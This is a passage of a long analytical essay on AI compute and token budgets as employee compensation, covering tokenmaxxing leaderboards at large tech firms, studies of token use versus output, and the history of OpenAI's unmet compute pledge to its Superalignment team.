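The allowances in existing policies are far smaller than the proposed ones, partly because of who gets them. A salesperson needs fewer tokens than an engineer who runs several agents at once. But an allowance can still be too small for the people who use AI most. Steve McMillan, chief executive of the software company Teradata, told Brady that some of his lead developers would use their whole monthly allocation in about three hours.

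Companies also used budgets to limit spending. Atlassian, another software company, gave its employees "AI wallets" in July 2026. Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026) presents the wallets as one of several new controls on AI use, although the name suggests money that belongs to the employee. A month earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping what their staff could use. These companies treated tokens more like a travel budget than a salary, which an employer could not cut mid-year to save money without facing resignations and perhaps lawsuits.

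Some managers would let engineers negotiate the cap. Max Christoff, chief technology officer of the legal software company Everlaw, told Chandonnet that engineers should have limits but that it should be easy to ask for more if they can use it. As with flex compute at OpenAI, people whose work is hard to express in tokens would have a weak case for more.

### Whether a token budget is pay

*Silicon Valley Wants to Pay Engineers in AI Compute. That's Weird*, an article on the commentary site AI Productivity, argues that compute for doing one's job is an operating expense, like a laptop or a good monitor. It counts compute as pay only if the worker can take it home, sell it or spend it on rent, and nothing in the table meets that test.

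The test is too strict, however. An employee can't sell employer-provided health insurance or spend it on rent, yet most people would count it as compensation. The same goes for a company car that an employee may drive on weekends. The car is valuable as pay because the employee can use it for something other than work.

In a paper on Mexican law, José Osorio of Universidad Anáhuac Puebla sets out a scale in which the legal treatment of a worker's token budget depends mainly on how freely the worker can use the tokens. Legal Theory Blog's *Osorio on AI Token Budgets for Workers* (2026) gives the paper's abstract.

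| Level | What the worker may do with the tokens | Treatment under Mexican law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use them only for work | Work tool, outside salary |
| 2 | Use them for personal purposes too | In-kind benefit, part of salary and taxable income |
| 3 | Spend a balance with several providers | Similar to a grocery voucher, but probably without the vouchers' favorable rules |
| 4 | Transfer them and pay for things with them | Possibly a "virtual asset", if the budget is not in a currency |

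Osorio concludes that tokens are not money at any level. Mexico's constitution requires employers to pay wages in legal tender, so they may add tokens to a salary but may not replace any of it with them. Huang's proposal would comply because he wants to add the tokens on top of base pay, but the retold version, in which tokens make up half the salary, would not.

Huang's tokens would probably stay at the first level, because he wants them to help engineers get more work done. A budget moves to the second level once the employer allows personal projects. Kunlun's subsidy covers tools from more than one company, as at the third level, but it is still a tool if staff may use it only for work. Mexican courts have no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco, and other countries may draw the lines differently. The scale is still useful for sorting offers, since it classifies a budget by what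 the worker may do with it, whatever the employer calls it.

These levels leave out a freedom that matters to researchers, which is choosing what to study. Suppose one safety researcher has $100,000 of compute for experiments a manager has chosen, and another has $100,000 of compute for any safety question that seems worthwhile. Both can use the compute only for work, so both are at level 1, but many scientists would accept a lower salary to have the second researcher's freedom. If compute works as pay for safety researchers, it is probably because it lets them choose their topics, and no tax authority would count that freedom as income.

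Another objection is that workers lose the budget when they leave. They do lose unused tokens, but they also lose unvested stock, which they don't own until a waiting period ends. New hires in the technology industry usually wait 12 months for their first shares. OpenAI halved that wait in April 2025 and dropped it altogether in December (Fortune, 2025). Someone who leaves OpenAI after three months can now keep some stock, but none of their unused compute.

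Departing workers keep the experience they gained with AI tools. Brock Simon, a former consultant at Bain & Company, told Chandonnet that restricted access to these tools had "really hurt some people's careers" at companies that adopted them slowly. Experience with AI, like a researcher's published results, comes from using compute, so a compute budget, unlike salary, rewards people only to the extent that they use it for their work.

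### GPUs in the contest for researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to build a new AI laboratory quickly by hiring researchers from its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that people were overlooking one of the main attractions, access to computing power. Candidates for other parts of Meta had asked him about the scope of the job, but Windows Central quotes him as saying that AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as saying that having the most compute per researcher helps Meta recruit as well as do research.

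If Zuckerberg's description is accurate, GPUs now give researchers status the way subordinates do for managers in most large companies. A manager with 200 staff is visibly more important than one with 20, which is partly why candidates used to ask about scope. A researcher with 2,000 GPUs and no staff can now have the same kind of rank. A lab can raise compute per researcher by hiring fewer people as well as by buying chips. That fits the small teams Zuckerberg described, but it also means that each additional colleague reduces everyone's share.

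According to Storyboard18's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg called many of the reported pay figures inaccurate and said that compute was "under-reported" as a reason for joining Meta. He had reasons to emphasize compute, since Meta was then in the news for extraordinary pay, and saying that recruits came for the research is more flattering to both them and the company. He gave no figures on how many recruits had turned down more money elsewhere.

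Fortune (2025) quoted Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who had heard from several people that Zuckerberg was offering at least $2 million a year. Das later said that offers to people at the biggest labs exceeded $10 million. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that one engineer, Pang, had an offer worth tens of millions a year, and CTech refers to reports of packages of up to $1 billion. Most of these accounts are second-hand, and Zuckerberg disputes them in general terms. But even at the lowest figure, Meta was offering recruits more money and more compute at the same time. Their decision to move therefore shows that the whole package was attractive, not how much the GPUs contributed.

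OpenAI tried to retain staff mainly with money, at least in the measures that became public. In August 2025 it gave some of its top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars (HR Grapevine, 2025). *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the maximum retention bonus at $1.5 million. Both cite The Wall Street Journal, and the difference may come from separate rounds of payments. Stock was the larger expense. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for about 4,000 employees in 2025, which implies a total of $6 billion, or about 46 percent of the company's revenue.

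At August 2026 rates, the median OpenAI researcher's inference cost about $150,000 a year, a tenth of the average stock award in 2025. The comparison is rough because a few very large grants raise the average and the two figures cover different groups of people. It still suggests that a rival would have to offer an implausibly large inference budget to replace the stock a researcher would typically lose by leaving.

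Compute for experiments can cost more than the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said his team's compute cost far more than its employees. Tunguz estimated that Anthropic would spend about $10 billion on training and inference in 2026, or $2 million for each of some 5,000 employees. Epoch AI's later figure for a single quarter, which also includes other infrastructure, was nearly as large. Most employees control none of this spending, and much of it goes to serving customers. But if a researcher gets to direct a few million dollars of GPU time, few other employers could match that.

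OpenAI may have used cash and stock to keep people because they are easier to hand out than compute. A company can issue stock to 500 people in a week, while GPUs promised to one team have to come from another. It is also possible that researchers care more about money, but that explanation is less simple. Offers of money also get more press coverage. If a research head quietly doubled someone's GPU allocation to stop them from leaving, few people outside the company would hear about it.

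Anthropic's best-documented measures let employees turn stock into cash without leaving. In 2025 it offered to buy up to 20 percent of each person's shares, up to a limit of $2 million, from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years (McKay, *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*). It was planning another sale in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026). Gülen (2026) reports that this sale would likely total $5 billion to $6 billion.

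Anthropic employees sold fewer shares than investors had hoped to buy. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributes this to optimism about the company, which is plausible, since the valuation had risen nearly sixfold in about a year. Employees may also have kept their shares because of commitment to the company's mission or for tax reasons. None of these reasons involves compute. In October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company submits before selling shares to the public, so employees may eventually be able to sell on an ordinary market.

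Employers have also appealed to mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff during Meta's recruiting drive that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Neuron Makers. He was trying to persuade people to refuse larger offers, but within weeks OpenAI was paying the bonuses. OpenAI was losing staff, so it suited the company to stress purpose in public, just as it suited Meta to stress compute when it was accused of buying people.

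Determining how researchers rank salary, GPUs and research agenda would require data on their choices. One could ask them to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in these respects, or collect the offers that each person received and turned down. Safety researchers would need a separate sample because some, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, have left labs with plenty of compute over how the companies handled safety. Those who left for that reason may value a GPU allocation differently from the engineers Meta recruited.

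### What safety researchers are offered

The clearest published offer to safety researchers is the Anthropic Fellows program, which pays people from outside the company to spend four months on a research project with an Anthropic mentor. Anthropic's job description for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, along with other research expenses. Over four months, the stipend totals just over $65,000 and the compute about $60,000.

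Fellows get about 92 cents of compute for each dollar of stipend, which is much more relative to pay than the allowances that made headlines. Huang proposed 50 cents per dollar of base pay, and Tunguz's example works out at 27 cents. However, the fellows' allowance has to cover experiments as well as an assistant, and by August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using nearly as much on inference alone.

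Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so they do not have to compete internally for GPUs. The published amount also does not depend on how much they used the month before. The program therefore removes one of the most worrying causes that might push researchers toward experiments, the need to protect their next allocation.

Anthropic's fellows program strongly influences the type of work fellows do, because it asks them to take on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities. Mentors pitch ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the projects. Someone who wants to spend four months on definitions or threat analysis would do better to apply elsewhere. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. By selecting for empirical researchers, the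 program can make Anthropic's safety team more experimental.

The program has also expanded beyond safety. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five workstreams, including machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. An applicant who mainly wants mentors and GPUs can now get both at Anthropic without choosing safety. That may draw some people away from the safety workstream, but those who remain are more likely to be interested in safety itself.

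Other funders combine money and compute in different proportions. OpenAI's Superalignment fellowship, announced in December 2023, offered graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. MATS, a training program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, provides a stipend and a compute budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and a separate offer of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Later rounds may have different terms.

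The British arrangement has an advantage for conceptual work. The project invites proposals in subjects such as complexity theory and game theory, and a theorist can take the grant and ignore the credits. When compute is a fixed part of the award, the theorist either leaves it unused or finds an experiment to spend it on. The $60,000 in compute can't pay for rent or another month of salary, so adding an experiment requires only the researcher's time.

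The terms of an offer aren't enough to tell whether researchers respond in this way. Two fellows might each spend their full allowance on testing a model for deception, though one had planned the experiment for a year and the other switched to it from a theoretical argument after seeing the budget. Their applications, spending and papers could look much the same. A funder could learn more by asking applicants for a research plan before telling them how much compute they would get, then giving randomly chosen groups different amounts and comparing the plans with the finished work.

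## What happened when employers tracked and ranked token use

Large employers ran a rough version of such an experiment in 2026, without randomly assigned groups. They counted the tokens each worker used, and some made the counts visible to managers and colleagues. Many workers responded with tokenmaxxing, using tokens mainly to raise their count.

### Meta's leaderboard

The best-documented case is Meta. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reports that Janelle Gale, the company's head of people, told staff in November 2025 that their reviews would cover "AI-driven impact" from 2026. Long Yue's *Meta Adjusts Its AI Performance Standards* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that Meta's performance system also tracked AI use itself, with token counts among its hundreds of metrics.

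A Meta employee then used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. The Information revealed it on April 6, 2026. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the leaderboard drew on the token use of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Meta also had a separate, official dashboard for software engineers. Claudeonomics offered only status, but employees who knew that Meta was tracking their tokens could easily think a high rank would help in their performance reviews.

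Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. The top user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times as much. Munis estimates that this user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

At the same price, Meta's total would come to about $300 million. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz puts it at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens. Both figures are probably too high, because model companies usually charge much less for stored text that an agent rereads. Orosz also expects that Meta paid a discounted rate, though the bill could still have exceeded $100 million.

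Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran an internal agent that consumed huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. Employees could read the prompts of top-ranked colleagues, which the engineers said showed throwaway work. One engineer blamed some outages on careless AI-written code. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) mentions meaningless code changes and transcription bots that staff ran to raise their totals. In *Agentics / Tech Things*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that a friend at Meta left two agents talking to each other all day. These accounts are anonymous or second-hand, and none establishes what share of the 60 trillion tokens was padding.

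The leaderboard disappeared two days after the story broke. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it voluntarily, without being asked by the company. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had earlier praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was, by Bosworth's estimate, "5x to 10x more productive". But Long reports that Bosworth warned in an April memo that token use was not a measure of impact.

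Cost then became the main concern. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that in June, Meta told about 6,000 employees it would track spending in real time, set limits and send alerts about unusual spikes. The Decoder adds that internal use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, and that Meta planned to introduce token budgets in 2027. On September 1, two executives told engineers that managers would no longer judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards. By then agents were assisting with 93 percent of Meta's code changes, so adoption had little room to grow.

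Even so, Meta still encouraged some heavy use. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that, at about the same time, the company was encouraging staff to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools. One long-serving engineer told Orosz they suspected the leaderboard was meant to generate records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its own coding model. No evidence has emerged for this, but if the engineer is right, some of the apparent waste was useful to Meta.

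### Minimum targets and visible spending elsewhere

Fear of ranking low can raise token use as much as hope of ranking high. Microsoft had kept an internal token leaderboard since January 2026. A fairly new engineer there told Orosz they were trying not to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes only to throw them away.

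Salesforce set an explicit minimum for spending on AI coding tools. In April, a desktop widget showed its engineers their own spending against the expected minimum of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. They could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if nobody wants to spend the most. Salesforce also had a monthly maximum, but engineers could exceed it by pressing a button.

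Amazon told employees that tokenmaxxing would not affect their reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching anyway, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard by mid-June, according to Constantin. WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) reported that at the end of October Amazon was still telling workers to stop padding their AI use. The habit may have outlasted the ranking, or employees may never have believed the assurance about reviews.

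The e-commerce company Shopify had fewer problems with a leaderboard it launched in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the biggest spenders about what they were building, so anyone padding their total risked embarrassment. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added automatic cutoffs for sudden jumps in spending, which caught runaway agents and exposed faults in its own systems.

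### From rankings to returns

By summer many employers were more worried about AI bills than about staff who were reluctant to use AI. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain describes clients whose token costs were doubling almost every other month. In her example, $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $48 million a year. Some companies began routing easy requests to cheaper models, which cuts spending without limiting how many requests employees can make.

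Others tried to compare spending with results. GitHub's Copilot dashboard now shows AI spending per developer, as a share of payroll, and alongside the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review and accept), according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). The coding-agent company Cognition planned to reserve heavy use for its most efficient engineers, as The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports. Such a policy makes tokens a reward for past performance, and its value depends on how well the company measures efficiency. If the company counts pull requests, engineers can raise their totals by splitting one request into three.

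### How closely token use follows output

The most direct evidence comes from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) matched the token use of 404 engineers to their commits, or saved code changes, over the five weeks from June 29 to August 2, 2026. They compared each engineer's heavy weeks with the same engineer's light ones, to remove the effect of lasting differences in skill and role. Doubling token use was associated with about 10 percent more commits, which is less than one extra commit in the median active week of eight.

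Agarwal and colleagues sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within a group, token use in a week at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that in a week at the 10th. Mostly the same engineers used the most tokens throughout the study, so a leaderboard at JetBrains would mainly have identified engineers who habitually work through agents.

The study also reviews earlier comparisons of tokens and output. One covers a company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the program). They did, but spending rose at least 20-fold. Two others come from firms that sell productivity software and only partly disclose their methods. The table shows all four results on a common scale, which assumes that every doubling of spending has the same proportional effect on output.

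| Comparison | Rise in token spending | Rise in output | Extra output per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same JetBrains engineer, different weeks | 2-fold | 1.1-fold | 10% |
| Lightest and heaviest tenth of users, vendor data | About 900-fold | Nearly 3-fold | About 12% |
| One company after an order to double pull requests | At least 20-fold | 2.09-fold | At most 19% |
| Developers who spend ten times more, vendor data | 10-fold | About 2-fold | About 23% |

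The comparisons differ in design and in how they measure output, but all suggest that output rises much more slowly than spending. Whether extra tokens are worth buying depends on how much the employer already spends on them. If an engineer costs $25,000 a month, doubling token use to get 10 percent more work would be a bargain at $200 of tokens a month but a poor investment at $20,000. None of the comparisons shows that the tokens caused the extra output, because engineers may use agents more when they have more to do.

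*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) finds that success rises at first with the length of a session with an agent, then levels off or falls, both in simulations and in real developer sessions. Difficult tasks take longer and fail more often, which could explain part of the pattern in the real sessions. The paper proposes giving employees a share of the value of verified results, with penalties for defective work.

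### Waste, habit and exploration

Tokens that produce no code may still be useful. At JetBrains, up to about two fifths of spending did not vary with the week's output. But in 89 percent of the agent evaluations that technical staff gave in a company survey, they reported using the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. Commit counts don't measure most of that work or the quality of the code.

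theahura argues that executives encouraged waste deliberately. A few months earlier, respected senior engineers had been refusing to use AI at all, and a crude target got them past their resistance. He adds that agents had since become good enough that spending more tokens generally gave better results. Microsoft's leaderboard offers some support for the first point, because several of its top five users were very senior engineers who had previously written little code. They may have been exploring a new way of working, or setting an example for their staff.

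An employer can separate exploration from gaming by removing the target and seeing which uses continue. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 office and other non-production staff to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month or pay a penalty. Only 14.8 percent of them had tried the assistant before the rule. Once it applied, 12 percent of users sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. People who had come to value the assistant would often have sent many more than 220, so most users probably had little interest in it beyond meeting the requirement. When the company lowered the target, total use fell and the mix of uses changed.

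This test can mistake a slow learner for someone gaming the target, for example when an employee needs six months of clumsy experiments to find a good use for an agent but the target falls after three months. Shopify's conversations with its heaviest users avoid this problem, but they take managers' time and work only if the manager can recognize when a failed experiment is promising.

### Rankings and unlimited use inside AI labs

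AI labs had the same contests. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column from March, reports that OpenAI had an internal token leaderboard. One engineer there processed 210 billion tokens in a week, about three times the weekly rate of Meta's top user. An AI entrepreneur quoted in the column estimates that an agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week, so the engineer's total would equal the use of 300 such agents.

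According to the same column, workers at AI labs had unlimited use of their employers' tools. One OpenAI employee said of colleagues' habits, "It doesn't seem sustainable". The column also mentions a Claude Code user "at Anthropic" who ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month, but it is unclear whether this user was an employee or a customer.

A leaderboard makes OpenAI's figures for agent use harder to interpret, because competition could explain part of the steep rise in its researchers' inference during 2026. Competition is more likely to have influenced the heaviest users than the median researcher, who has no chance of coming first. But rankings can affect people in the middle too, as they did the Salesforce engineers who aimed for just above average.

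With unlimited use, researchers have no inference allocation to protect, but status is still a motive, and so is the competition for experiment compute.

### Why safety researchers may respond differently

Neither the column nor the studies are specifically about safety researchers. The engineers' behavior shows that people respond to a visible count even when it has no formal effect on their pay, and the multitask problem suggests that researchers would too. But much of what the engineers did was padding, which takes little time. An engineer who leaves two agents talking to each other wastes the company's money but still has the whole day for real work.

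Safety researchers may find it harder to pad their token use, because colleagues read one another's plans and results and would notice an experiment with no purpose. A researcher who wants to rank highly then needs a use of compute that looks legitimate, such as an experiment larger than its question requires. That experiment would pass peer review, but it could take weeks that might have gone to threat analysis. Peer judgment could therefore reduce obvious waste but further distort which projects researchers choose, unless reviewers also ask whether a smaller study would have been enough.

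Researchers' output is also harder to count than engineers', so managers may be more tempted to look at token use. Managers would learn even less about researchers this way than JetBrains would have learned about its engineers. At JetBrains, all the available work metrics together explained 38 percent of the differences in engineers' spending.

The cost pressure that ended tokenmaxxing elsewhere is weaker at a lab that runs its own models. Meta was paying other companies for many of its tokens, and the bill grew until executives acted. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its models, which is probably well below what it charges customers, so heavy use by staff can continue for longer before anyone objects. But GPUs are still scarce, and capacity that serves 300 idle agents is unavailable for experiments. Researchers who have to wait for that capacity may never learn the reason for the delay.

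## What safety teams were promised and what they received

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of safety researchers having to wait for GPUs. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team was set up to solve. Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. The people involved still disagree about what the company promised and why the GPUs did not arrive.

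### The July 2023 pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team on July 5. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and "superalignment" meant doing this for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

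The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at safety research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team would develop AI assistants to help people evaluate answers they couldn't judge alone. It would automate the search for bad behavior in models and for warning signs in their internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. All of this work requires running or training models on a large scale.

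The leaders had therefore chosen a compute-heavy program by the time they announced the GPUs. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". OpenAI called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged successful machine learning researchers to switch to it even if they had never worked on it. A promise of compute would appeal to those people, so the pledge may have changed who joined, but it is less likely to have changed what existing staff wanted to study. Most of the company's earlier alignment team moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

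According to the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), OpenAI also announced the pledge at the UK government's AI Safety Summit that November. The index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the pledge among OpenAI's public commitments.

### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI made the promise twice in the announcement, in different terms. Just after introducing the team, it dedicated 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calling the team its main research bet but saying it expected many other teams to contribute. The opening suggests that the team would get the full 20 percent, while the later passage would allow OpenAI to divide it among several teams.

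The amount was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which a reader could take to include future purchases.

To see how much these readings differ, suppose OpenAI's compute in July 2023 supplied 100 units a year and its total supply then doubled annually. Both numbers are illustrative.

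| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of OpenAI's compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new supply | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 supply every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| A fifth of one year's supply, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.8% |

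The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The phrase "secured to date" counts against including new supply, although "secured" might cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If the base stays fixed while the company grows, even 20 units a year would be a small share of the company's compute by the fourth year. A back-loaded schedule would technically keep the promise but leave the team with very little compute for three of its four years.

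### Refused requests and a lost sponsor

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. It got its GPUs through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra compute between budgets. The team apparently had to compete for GPUs like any other team, rather than draw on a guaranteed share without asking.

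In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. He never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until the following May. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Five of them said that the team had even more trouble getting compute after the crisis.

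Another source disputed this account and said the team had been short of GPUs from the beginning. If the shortage began only when Sutskever lost power, then a safety team needs a powerful sponsor to get GPUs and can lose them in a dispute unrelated to its research. An earlier shortage would be worse, because it would mean that even a cofounder whose main focus was the team's research could not get it the GPUs the company had publicly promised. Both accounts may be partly right, since an early shortage could have become more severe.

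Leike's statement is consistent with a compute shortage that worsened. He resigned in May 2024, the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, adding that the research was getting harder to do. He also accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety culture. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

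Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested stock. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to take back their stock if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. The threat may have kept other critics quiet, but people who talk to a reporter despite it may be unusually unhappy with their employer, so their accounts could be harsher than a typical team member's.

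### One or two percent, on old chips

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, less than it had been promised. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

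A team with older chips has a smaller share of the computing power than its share of GPUs suggests. If its chips do a third as much work per hour as the company's other chips, a team with 2 percent of the chips has about 0.7 percent of the computing power. Old chips may also have too little memory for the largest models, which would make some experiments impractical however many hours the team received. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether the 1 to 2 percent already accounts for chip quality.

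Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. If that sum covered all four years, each of 25 members would have had $40 million of compute. At the same prices, 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute would be worth $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million per person. That is $500,000 to $1 million a year, roughly three to six times the rate at which Anthropic's fellows receive compute. These figures are rough, and old chips would be worth less, but the estimates suggest that the team could have had far too little compute for its own plans and still been well supplied by the standards of researchers outside the large labs.

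According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

This is the clearest evidence that a lab has used compute to keep safety researchers, but most of that compute never arrived. A researcher who turned down an extra $30,000 elsewhere for the GPUs got little in return. An employee with unvested stock at least has a written schedule of how much will vest and when. OpenAI's announcement set no yearly amounts, specified no type of chip and made no executive responsible for delivery, so researchers had little to hold the company to.

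The two investigations may share sources, so they are not fully independent, but their findings are compatible. In its first year, the team received far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and probably less than the 5 percent it would have had if the pledge had been spread evenly. The reported share of 1 to 2 percent is consistent with the start of a back-loaded schedule. But if OpenAI had been planning a large increase in the fourth year, Murati could have told Leike to wait, and the answer attributed to her suggests there was no such plan.

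### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In the summer of 2024, US senators asked whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied in a letter that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years. It wrote that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company and was still upholding it. Altman gave the same account in public.

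The 2023 announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI did mention four years and contributions from many teams. But the letter broadened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and other problems with current models. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, the company could keep the promise in the letter without devoting any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

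If the commitment is read as covering four years, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it, so critics cannot yet prove that the company has broken its literal terms. OpenAI has not published a running total, so outsiders also cannot tell whether it is on course.

Altman and Brockman also had a different view of which safety work deserved the resources. In their reply to Leike they called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and careful consideration at every step. Kahn interprets this as a much greater emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers may guess wrongly about future systems, whereas a failure in a current model is real and can be fixed. The case against it is that methods that depend on people checking a model's work could pass every test until models become too capable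 for people to check, which may leave little time to find other methods.

Most of the Superalignment program consisted of experiments that used current models to imitate future problems, so "theoretical" describes it poorly. OpenAI's leaders and the team disagreed about which dangers to study, but both wanted to use GPUs to study them. Neither side had an obvious advocate for conceptual work.

### Which projects survived and where people went

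The team's best-known project, the weak-to-strong study, came out weeks after the board crisis. No public source names the more ambitious ideas that Kahn's source described as stalled. The automated alignment researcher is plausibly one of them, because OpenAI had said it would use vast amounts of compute, but none of the sources confirms this. Without knowing what the team could not do, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI refused GPUs to important research or to weak proposals.

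Parts of the program continued after the team ended. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety subteams and projects in its answers for the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Both lists also include interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models, and research on oversight and scheming. The project names don't show how many people or GPUs each project has, but the lists suggest that OpenAI gave up the team and its special status more completely than it gave up the research topics.

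Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI remained in August 2024 (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The group of 30 overlapped with the Superalignment team but was not identical to it. Those who had left included Collin Burns, the lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, and the cofounder John Schulman. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

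Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence. All three kept working at organizations that train large models, so their moves aren't evidence of a shift from experiments to conceptual work.

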